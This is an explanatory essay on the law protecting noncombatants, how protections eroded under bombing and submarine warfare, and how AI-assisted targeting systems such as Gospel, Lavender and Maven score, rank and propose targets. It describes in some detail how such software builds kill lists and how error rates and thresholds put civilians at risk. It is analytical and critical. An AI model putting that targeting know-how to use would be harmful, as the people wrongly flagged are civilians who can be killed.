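# How new military technologies eroded the protection of noncombatants, and what that means for AI targeting

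## Who and what is protected in war, and how a protection can erode

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how armed forces may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. One of its main purposes is to protect noncombatants. These are civilians who take no part in the fighting, medics, chaplains, prisoners, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight. The law forbids attacking them. An attack on a military target may still lawfully kill civilians, and much of the law concerns how many such deaths an attacker may accept and what the attacker must do to avoid them.

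In the twentieth century, two new weapons put these protections under heavy strain. Bombers could reach cities far behind the front, and submarines could sink merchant ships but had no room for the crews. By 1945 air forces were burning whole cities. In *'The most humane of all weapons'*, the political scientists Goddard and Larkin (2023) put the dead of a single night's raid on Tokyo at over 100,000. There are now similar fears about AI-assisted target generation, in which software that learns from data finds, ranks or proposes people and places to attack, and a human gives approval. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the rules require and what it would mean for one of them to erode.

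### From 1868 to 1977

States began to write these limits down in the nineteenth century. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, mainly a ban on small explosive bullets, they agreed that weakening the enemy's armed forces was the only legitimate object of war. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 added rules on methods of fighting, including a ban on bombarding undefended towns, villages and buildings. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 covered the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians, but their rules on civilians dealt mostly with life under enemy control and hardly at all with bombing. *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions that applies mainly to wars between states, filled that gap. Until then, according to an introduction to the treaty on the legal website lagen.nu, custom and the Hague rules had governed the subject, and newer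 states had played no part in drafting those rules.

### The four rules

Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and a few similar fighting groups. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A crowd of civilians keeps its civilian status even if a few fighters are among them. Article 51 also outlaws attacks whose main purpose is to spread terror, and any bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a city as one. That wording fits area bombing, which aims at a whole district or city.

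Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralization would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because that advantage depends on the circumstances, an object's status can change. A bridge may be a military objective in the week when tanks are about to cross it but not a month later.

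The proportionality rule, in articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attacker who had good reason to expect no civilian deaths has not broken the rule if a family turns out to be in the cellar. Launching an attack that is expected to cause a massacre breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode. There is no common measure for civilian harm and military advantage, and the articles give no method for finding one.

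Article 57 contains the last of the four rules, precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

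A few other articles matter to the history of new weapons. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Article 51 bans reprisals against civilians. A reprisal is a normally unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own unlawful acts. Under the same article, the attacker's duties still apply when the enemy uses civilians as shields. Article 49 applies the rules on attack to warfare at sea only where it may affect people and objects on land, so the crew of a torpedoed merchant ship must depend on other law for protection.

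### Doubt, and who has agreed to what

Attackers often do not know exactly who or what they are looking at, so protection depends heavily on how the law treats doubt. Under article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under article 52, attackers who are in doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, must presume that the enemy is not using it for military action.

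Some governments have accepted weaker protections than these. The United Kingdom has declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect troops (Dutch Treaty Database, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). It also reserved the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures that the treaty otherwise forbids, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government.

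The United States at first denied that customary law contained a presumption that people and objects are protected from attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 said that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep soldiers and civilians apart. After years of criticism from academics and members of Congress, the Pentagon reversed itself in July 2023, as *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) recounts. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless a good-faith assessment of the available information indicates a military objective. Being a man of military age is not enough to overcome the presumption. But the revision sets no fixed standard of evidence, and a commander who acts in good faith and takes feasible steps to verify the target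 may attack "even if they have some doubt". In its announcement the Department of Defense added that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". Some lawyers thought the revision still went too far. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts objected to the word "presumption" itself.

The Dutch Treaty Database lists China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom among the parties to the Protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified. India, Israel and Türkiye are not on the list. So the treaty does not bind the United States, Israel or Iran, whose wars have prompted most of the recent argument about AI targeting. But customary international law, meaning general practice that states accept as law, still binds them, and it includes the core of these rules. The International Court of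 Justice called distinction one of the "cardinal principles" of humanitarian law in 1996, as Jose-Thota notes in *The Fog of Protection* (2011). There is still dispute over how much of the detail, including the doubt rule, is custom.

### A barracks beside a school

A hypothetical case shows how the tests apply together. A company of 120 infantry lives in a barracks at the edge of a town. A wall separates the barracks from a primary school with 200 pupils. The enemy air force wants to destroy the barracks.

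Under the principle of distinction, the pilots may aim at the soldiers and their barracks, but not at the pupils, the teachers or the company's medic. A fuel depot four streets away is a separate target, so the pilots may not carpet-bomb the whole neighborhood to hit both it and the barracks.

The barracks is a military objective by its nature, and destroying it would hurt the enemy while the company lives there. If the soldiers had left for good, the barracks might no longer meet the second condition in article 52. The school is a civilian object. If a blurred satellite image shows a truck at its gate, leaving its use in doubt, the law requires the planners to treat the school as civilian. If they learn that soldiers are storing rockets in the gymnasium, the school becomes a military objective through its use. The pupils remain civilians, and the other two tests still apply to any attack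 that might kill them.

To judge proportionality, the planners weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of destroying one infantry company. They estimate that a large bomb would kill 40 children at 10 a.m. and at most a caretaker at 2 a.m. The daytime attack looks excessive on almost any reading, and the night attack looks lawful. Cases in between are harder to judge. If the company is due to lead an assault the next day, destroying it is worth more, though nobody can say how many more children's deaths that would justify. Australia and the United Kingdom have both declared that the relevant advantage is that of the attack considered as a whole. Planners who follow them may count the strike's contribution to a larger operation, which tends to increase the military advantage they weigh against civilian harm.

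Precautions would probably rule out the morning attack even if it passed the proportionality test, because waiting until night achieves about the same thing with less harm to civilians. The planners also have to check their facts. Examples in the revised American manual include comparing the location with a list of sites not to strike, reviewing old target files at intervals, and getting a fresh look from the air. An old file might show the school as part of the barracks. Strikes have hit schools, including one in Minab, Iran, in 2026. If buses pull up at the school at midnight, someone must call off the attack, although the United Kingdom understands this duty to fall only on those with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. If another barracks in open country offers a similar advantage, the air force should bomb that one instead.

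The defender is also at fault, because article 58 requires states to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. But the defender's breach does not release the attacker from any of the duties above.

### The law and the moral idea

The legal rules grew out of an older conviction that it is wrong to kill people who are not fighting. Goddard and Larkin cite scholars who trace this conviction from Greek and Roman texts through Augustine and the Catholic just war tradition to the formal laws of war of the nineteenth century. A common form of the moral idea protects people because they are innocent or harmless, but legal protection depends on status and conduct, so soldiers may lawfully attack a sleeping conscript who hates the war but not a civilian who cheers for it.

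Moral standards and treaty law can also change separately. Between the world wars, some air power advocates argued that bombing cities was the moral course because the terror would end wars quickly or deter them altogether. They could propose this rival moral standard without any change to a treaty.

Fighters may have their own moral ideas about who deserves protection. Jose-Thota interviewed former belligerents from several African conflicts and experts in humanitarian law, and found that neither the fighters nor the experts agreed, among themselves or with each other, on which civilians an armed group may target. Some of the fighters' distinctions were based on age or sex, others on whether a person had refused to help or had ignored an order to evacuate. People who explain past killings have reason to make themselves look principled, but Jose-Thota responds that some of the accounts describe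 restraint or violence that went against the speaker's own interests. If that is right, some attacks on civilians come from people who believe they are obeying the rule protecting civilians, and a written prohibition alone would not stop them.

### What counts as erosion

Norm erosion is a lasting weakening of a shared rule. It shows when those who break the rule no longer need an excuse, or when those bound by it reinterpret it to permit what it once forbade. This definition is narrow because several other things can be mistaken for erosion.

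A plain violation does not necessarily weaken a rule. Lesch and Marxsen (2023) point out in *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War* that violators usually invoke the rule they are breaking, which in principle confirms it, and that other states' reactions can leave the rule stronger than before. Their main case is the ban on aggressive war. Commentators have repeatedly declared that ban dead since at least 1970, yet 141 states voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The states that withheld support held more than half of the world's population, so the evidence is mixed, but so many states would not have voted this way if the rule had lost all force.

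Open dispute about what a rule means can lead to erosion, but it is also distinct from it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, asked when such disputes strengthen a norm and when they weaken it. Drawing on contemporary and historical cases, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found in their book *International Norm Disputes* that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims, and tend to stay robust when the dispute is about how to apply them, provided that it does not become permanent. The American dispute over the presumption of civilian status was of the more dangerous kind because it was about whether a rule existed, but it ended in 2023 with the rule stronger than before.

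Lesch and Marxsen identify a weakness in the division between a rule's core and its application. A government can present a radically new claim as a mere interpretation of the old rule. Their example is preemptive self-defense against remote threats, which its advocates present as ordinary self-defense under the UN Charter. Such a change alters the core while appearing only to apply it, so reinterpreting a rule belongs in the definition of erosion alongside openly defying it.

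Some scholars doubt that erosion happens much. *Why norms rarely die* lists rules that others have declared dead or dying, including the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare, and argues that compliance merely fluctuates while interpretations shift and exceptions come and go. The argument is persuasive about whether norms die, but weaker about whether they keep protecting people. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) distinguishes abolishing a norm from limiting it, and limiting a norm can be enough to get people killed. For example, a ban on attacking civilians could remain in every military manual while fewer people counted as civilians.

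### Was there anything to erode before 1939?

A serious objection to the usual story, that bombing eroded the protection of noncombatants, is that the rules against it never bound anyone in the first place. The Hague rule protected undefended towns, but it was unclear whether a few anti-aircraft guns or a garrison on the outskirts made a town defended. Goddard and Larkin describe how states never adopted the air warfare rules that negotiators drew up at The Hague in 1922–23, and how the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 rejected a proposal to abolish all bombing from the air. The moral standard was also unsettled, since advocates of terror bombing were still defending it in public. And European powers had already bombed colonial populations whom they called uncivilized, so whatever restraint existed did not cover everyone.

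The objection is largely right about the law of air war. Much of what happened between 1939 and 1945 resulted from a failure to form a rule. But the older moral prohibition on deliberately killing civilians was real, and it could weaken. At sea there was also a written rule that could erode, the 1936 protocol on submarines.

The position is nearly the reverse with AI targeting, because the four rules already exist in detail. Most states have ratified them, and customary law binds the rest to their core. If practice departs from the rules, the departure can be measured against a written text. But the Protocol contains nothing on how far a commander may rely on a machine's recommendation when verifying a target, and on that point states could again fail to make a rule before practice becomes entrenched.

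### Signs to look for

Since nobody can observe a norm directly, the evidence has to come from behavior around it:

- Attackers stop offering excuses. A government that denies hitting a school, or calls it an accident, still treats the rule as something it must answer to, unless the excuse is openly cynical. One that sees no need to explain does not.
- A definition changes, so that people or objects that were off limits become lawful targets.
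- Nobody investigates or punishes breaches, even clear ones.
- Other states imitate the practice and cite it as precedent.

Any one of these signs is weak evidence that a protection has eroded, because punishment is rare even for breaches of strong rules, and a definition can change in civilians' favor, as the American one did in 2023. Several signs together, over years and in more than one country, would be hard to explain any other way.

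Recent American policy shows how difficult the judgment is while events are under way. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening the safeguards for compliance with the law of war. Hegseth removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) draws on accounts from more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, who described broader target categories and a lower level of authorization for lethal force. In 2025, the administration also ended a Pentagon program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

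Broader target categories change the definition of a target, at least as a matter of policy, and the loss of lawyers makes investigation and punishment less likely. These reports cannot establish that the change will last or that other states share it, and there is some evidence that other states do not. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that members of a multinational group on protecting civilians in combat met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without a delegation from the United States, which had co-founded the effort.

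## How AI-assisted target generation works

Whether AI targeting software weakens the protection of noncombatants depends partly on what it does at each stage of an attack and what it leaves to people. Armed forces have mostly added it piece by piece to a process officers used to carry out by hand. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) presents an account of the American process by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of particular strikes, and planners turn the result into orders for aircrews. Software now speeds up several of these steps.

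### From sensor to strike

Target generation begins with collecting data. Drones and satellites supply images, radars supply positions, and intelligence agencies intercept calls and messages. Phones also reveal their locations. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly tracked more than a million phones in October 2023 to see how many people had left the north. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that the usual method, which estimates a phone's position from the towers it can reach, is too imprecise to show exactly where someone is. People also lend, sell and lose their phones, so a phone may not be with its owner.

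Software then links records from different sources to the same place, object or person, a step called fusion. One record may link a phone to a number, another may link that number to a name, and a third may link the name to an address. If someone else now uses the phone, every later step may concern the wrong person.

The software then searches the fused data for targets, which can be objects or people. Computer vision software finds objects. Developers train a neural network on labeled images until it can draw a box around a truck or a missile launcher in a new image, and an analyst can check the result by looking at the picture. Other software scores people by how closely their calls, contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters. These scores are much harder to check, because membership in an armed group is rarely visible.

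Ranking turns these results into a list. Staff may sort objects by military importance. For people, they set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a candidate for attack.

A human then approves or rejects each candidate, and the legal duty to verify the target matters most at this stage. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, follows an invented man called Christo through this stage, using technology that exists. A machine translation of a text from his phone contains the words "launching soon". His score for likely membership of the enemy army is seven out of ten, which is the threshold. The analyst sees that about 30% of his Facebook connections belong to that army, that he has called its members six times in two weeks, and that cameras have spotted him near its base. All of this could also be true of a man who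 lives in a garrison town and has a brother in the army. The analyst cannot read the original message, has only minutes to decide, and confirms the score.

Software can also help choose the weapon by comparing how close aircraft are, how much fuel they have and what they carry. At about the same time, planners estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. Some armies set a limit on how many civilian deaths they will allow, and their planners compare the estimate with that limit. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, found that Israeli software made such estimates in Gaza by combining drone footage with smartphone signals.

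After the strike, analysts or software compare new images with old ones, and a target that survived may go back on the list. The images readily show a collapsed roof, but it is hard to tell from them who was under it. If staff record the dead as fighters because the system had flagged them, the system will look more accurate than it is, and any model later trained on those records will learn the mistake.

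### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software of this kind is called decision support because it recommends targets and a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Some warships carry guns that can track and fire at incoming missiles by themselves. The Israeli and American systems described below do not fire weapons. A pilot can drop an unguided bomb designed decades ago on an address that the software proposed.

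A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover these systems. But the legal category is a poor guide to how much the human contributes. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. An Israeli intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the army's data-processing systems. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends formally complies with both policies.

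### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) to attack. Much of the early detail comes from *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. It drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. On November 2, 2023, less than four weeks after the Hamas-led attack on Israel that began the war, the IDF itself announced that Habsora used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

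The Post's sources described the Gospel as a group of hundreds of predictive algorithms. Soldiers use it to query "the pool", a single repository for the military's intelligence, and it returns the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. Developers trained one image-recognition algorithm to search thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the army's list of targets ready for attack.

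The Gospel reportedly also recommends the homes of suspected militants as targets. Those recommendations depend on an earlier judgment about a person, and the Post's sources said that scores from Lavender fed into the Gospel.

### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) described a program of the same name that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Four of them said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer called that the peak and said the number kept changing with the threshold for marking someone.

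Intelligence staff arrived at the reported error rate of about 10% by manually checking a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name, the sources said.

In a February 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabeled learning, in which developers give a program a list of known militants and unlabeled data on a much larger population. The program learns what distinguishes the known militants and then searches everyone else for the same traits. Traits that could raise a person's score reportedly included sharing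 a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

Because the training data for this method contain no confirmed civilians, they cannot show how often the program flags civilians by mistake. A newly flagged person may be a militant whom intelligence had missed or a civilian with similar habits. War also changes what the traits mean. By late November 2023 the fighting had displaced most of Gaza's population, so moving house or borrowing a phone no longer set anyone apart. Outsiders disagree about which method Lavender uses. An analysis published by the Lieber Institute describes it as supervised learning, which relies on labeled examples.

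In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that every target meets the legal definition. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender and Habsora as tools that support intelligence analysis and objects that media reports relied on unidentified sources.

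Part of this dispute is about words. A score for the likelihood that someone is a militant is a prediction in any ordinary sense, though an army that leaves the final decision to an analyst can still say that its software does not identify anyone. The evidence that the army had a scoring tool is strong. The Unit 8200 officer said in the lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," and three people familiar with the systems described Lavender's scoring to the Post. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

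The figures of 37,000 and 10% are less well supported, because they come from +972's unnamed officers. The Guardian's coverage does little to corroborate them, since +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, urged caution because the IDF had given nobody independent access. He added that if things were going wrong, the fault lay with the rules humans had set, not with malfunctioning machines. That is a fair point about responsibility, but a badly chosen threshold can kill people even when the machine works as designed.

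### The Maven Smart System

The United States has publicly shown far more of its own system, the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the American military. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon program for analyzing drone video. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

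The most detailed description of AI-assisted target generation is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. In 2024 the version of Maven used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources and put them on one map. Computer-vision models search live video from drones and satellites and mark possible targets with yellow boxes, which analysts can confirm or correct. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user picks a detected target and the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had previously needed eight or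 nine separate systems for this and had moved the detections between them by hand.

The system includes a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Palantir added Anthropic's model Claude after the two companies announced a partnership in November 2024. Claude lets officers ask the system questions in ordinary language, summarizes documents, and can look for patterns among thousands of detections made by the vision models.

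Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate other modules and does not directly recommend targets. It also notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate large language models. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by category, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Both accounts may be right. If an officer asks for the ten most important radar stations, other software may have found all the stations, but a model that helps decide which ten to list still influences what people bomb.

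Claude is also replaceable. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with a designation that requires its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks.

### Why a single error rate misleads

The number of civilians a scoring system puts at risk depends on both its accuracy and the share of fighters in the population, which statisticians call the base rate. In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters and 980,000 are civilians. An army runs a classifier over all of them, first with a strict threshold and then with a looser one.

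| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 (90% of fighters) | 19,000 (95% of fighters) |
| Civilians flagged | 9,800 (1% of civilians) | 29,400 (3% of civilians) |
| Total flagged | 27,800 | 48,400 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 65% | 39% |

With the strict threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred, yet more than a third of the people on the list are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so even a small percentage of them is a large number of people. The looser threshold adds 20,600 names, and only 1,000 of them, about 5%, belong to fighters.

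An official could truthfully give any of four error rates for the strict version: it misses 10% of fighters, it flags 1% of civilians, it misclassifies 1.2% of all adults, and 35% of the people it flags are civilians. The 1.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that flagged nobody would misclassify only 2%. The 35% figure matters most to anyone deciding whether to attack the people on the list, and it is not apparent from the other three.

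If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender's 10% was the last and most relevant kind of error rate, the share of selected people who were selected wrongly, because staff had sampled people the program had already selected. Applied to 37,000 names, it would mean about 3,700 mistakes. Even a 10% rate would be hard to achieve. In the invented population, for 90% of the list to be fighters, a classifier that caught 18,000 fighters could flag at most 2,000 civilians, or 0.2% of them.

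What the checkers counted as correct matters more than the size of the sample, since a random sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only about three percentage points. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration, so if the checkers accepted any affiliation with Hamas, the sample would overstate how many of those selected were fighters. The threshold changed too, and one officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A sample drawn at one threshold gives almost no information about the names that a lower one adds, and in the example above nearly all of those were civilians. Sylvia (2025) argues that even with a high-quality system, a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

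Human review can correct many of these errors. Suppose that analysts examine all 27,800 names on the strict list and remove 80% of the civilians, but also 10% of the fighters. That leaves 16,200 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so 89% of the remaining names are fighters. But the analysts need evidence that the program did not use. If they only reread the phone records that produced the score, they will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

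### What software can do better than people

Software's clearest advantage is how much material it can search. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 American soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 people. That comparison measured how efficiently they processed targets, not whether fewer civilians would have died.

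Software is also less affected by grief and anger than people are. One of the officers who spoke to +972 trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The argument has some force, because people who have just suffered an atrocity are poor judges of doubtful cases. But the same people also choose the threshold and decide what happens to the list.

Checking targets for protected sites may be the most promising use of AI. A missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that analysts overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Klare is less certain that AI played no part, and writes that, according to a preliminary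 military assessment, the site was on an AI-generated target list. Either way, a program that compared every target file with recent images, maps and business listings might have caught the error.

False alarms do much less harm when software is used to warn that a target may be a civilian site. Wrongly adding a person to a target list may kill a civilian, whereas a false warning that a barracks might be a school takes up some of an analyst's time. An army can therefore accept many false warnings to find the rare real school. The risk is that staff come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a site is safe to attack.

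There is little evidence so far that armies have reduced civilian deaths in this way. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage", but the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, though detecting it did not show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm laborers going home from an olive press, but the American military rejected the claim of civilian harm. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in its early years in Somalia. However, the Pentagon still keeps secret how many strikes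 Maven assisted, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in that war.

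## Gradual escalation: exceptions, reprisals and growing missions

The software that helped American forces choose targets in Iran in 2026 began nine years earlier as a way to label drone video. Its role grew through gradual escalation, in which people justify each step by pointing out how little it differs from the one before. They would often have rejected a proposal to go straight from the first step to the final one.

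Gradual escalation takes at least three forms. In a colonial exception, a state claims to follow a rule at home but doesn't apply it to a distant people, and the practice this allows may later spread. In a ladder of reprisals, each side answers the enemy's latest breach with one of its own, often slightly worse. In a growing mission, an organization acquires a tool for one task and then uses it for others, without provocation from an enemy.

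### Colonial bombing

On November 1, 1911, during Italy's war to take Libya from the Ottoman Empire, the pilot Giulio Gavotti threw small bombs by hand onto oases near Tripoli. His flight is usually considered the first bombing from an airplane. Evangelista (2016), in *Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones*, cites the letter in which Gavotti described it.

Britain made bombing a regular method of rule. Its aircraft bombed Afghanistan in 1919 and Somaliland in 1920, and in 1922 the Royal Air Force (RAF) took over from the army as the main force controlling Iraq. Under "air control", an official would demand that a village pay its taxes or hand over a wanted man. Aircraft dropped warning leaflets, and if the village still refused, they bombed houses and livestock until it gave in. Supporters said that this was cheaper than sending columns of infantry and killed fewer people. The comparison had some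 merit, since infantry also burned villages. But air control worked by making ordinary life impossible for everyone in the village, including people who had no say in whether it complied. In 1924 Arthur Harris, a squadron commander in Iraq who later led the British bombing of Germany, reported that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its inhabitants.

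Other powers did the same. France bombarded Damascus in 1925, Spain bombed the Rif in Morocco, and Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft over Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

In March 1933 Britain submitted a draft treaty to the World Disarmament Conference that would have abolished bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". The exception gave other delegations a reason to doubt Britain's sincerity, but the conference failed mainly for other reasons, above all Germany's withdrawal that October.

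It is harder to show that colonial bombing led to the bombing of European cities. German airships had attacked British towns in 1915, before the RAF existed, and those raids strongly influenced British doctrine between the wars. Harris might well have burned German cities even if he had never served in Iraq. The colonial record is better evidence of how limited the norm against attacking civilians was. In June 1938 Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told the House of Commons that deliberate attacks on civilians were against international law, while British aircraft were still bombing villages on the northwest frontier of India.

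### Reprisals from the air, 1914 to 1940

German airships bombed Liège and Antwerp in August 1914 and first raided Britain on January 19, 1915, killing four people in Norfolk. Kaiser Wilhelm II at first kept London off limits. He then allowed attacks on its docks, extending them in May to the districts east of the Tower and in July to nearly the whole city. In June 1915 the French bombed Karlsruhe and called it a reprisal for German raids on open towns. By 1917 Germany had a long-range airplane, the Gotha. A Gotha raid on June 13 killed 162 people in London, including 18 children at a school in Poplar. The British set up an independent air force the next year and stepped up their own raids on German towns. German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the war.

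On September 1, 1939, as World War II began, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers to declare that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Because the promise depended on the enemy's conduct, each government had reason to present its first raid as retaliation for one by the other side.

Germany was already bombing Polish towns that day. On September 25 its aircraft dropped high explosive and incendiaries on besieged Warsaw. By common estimates, shells and bombs killed 20,000 or more civilians there during the siege. German commanders said that Warsaw was a defended city that had refused to surrender. This was a serious argument, because the Hague rule protected only undefended towns. Britain and France did not retaliate against German cities.

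On May 14, 1940, German bombers reached Rotterdam while officers were still negotiating the garrison's surrender. Some crews saw the recall flares and turned back. The others started a fire that destroyed the city center, and about 850 people died. Early reports in Allied countries put the dead at 30,000. The next day the British cabinet authorized bombing east of the Rhine.

The historian Richard Overy gives the military crisis in France, where the front was collapsing that same week, more weight than Rotterdam in explaining the British decision. British aircraft had already bombed Mönchengladbach on the night of May 11, three days before Rotterdam. On May 10, German crews who had lost their way bombed the German city of Freiburg and killed 57 people. German propagandists blamed the Allies and later used Freiburg to justify attacks on British cities.

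Historians disagree about whether a navigational error led to the Blitz. In the older account, German crews looking for targets along the Thames got lost on the night of August 24, 1940, and bombed London against Hitler's orders. Winston Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night and several times afterwards. Hitler responded in a speech on September 4 by promising to wipe out British cities, and the Luftwaffe began the mass bombing of London on September 7. Overy and others doubt that the error led to the Blitz, because German planners already wanted a heavy attack on London to prepare for an invasion, and bombs had been falling on the city's outskirts for days. If these historians are right, the raids on Berlin affected the timing of the attack and supplied a justification, but it would probably have come anyway.

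Historians have also argued for decades over who started bombing cities. Evangelista cites a study of West German historians titled "England's sole responsibility?" The answer depends partly on whether bombing a besieged city such as Warsaw is the same kind of act as bombing a city far behind the front. If so, Germany clearly came first; otherwise, there is a case that Britain did, in May 1940. On either reading, reprisal alone does not explain the sequence. By February 1942, when a directive made civilian morale the main target, British bombing no longer depended on a fresh German provocation.

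### Submarines and the duty to save the crew

The rule at sea was clearer. A warship could stop an enemy merchant ship, search it and capture it. If the captors could not bring the ship into port, they could sink it, but only after moving everyone aboard to a place of safety. Submarines were badly suited to following this rule. They had no room for a merchant crew and no spare sailors to take over a captured ship, and a single hidden gun could sink a surfaced submarine.

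In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone where it would sink merchant ships on sight, and called this retaliation for the British blockade. On May 7 a German submarine torpedoed the liner Lusitania, and 1,198 people died. American protests forced Germany to restrict its attacks, first on passenger liners and from May 1916 on merchant ships in general. On February 1, 1917, Germany dropped these restrictions, and the United States entered the war in April.

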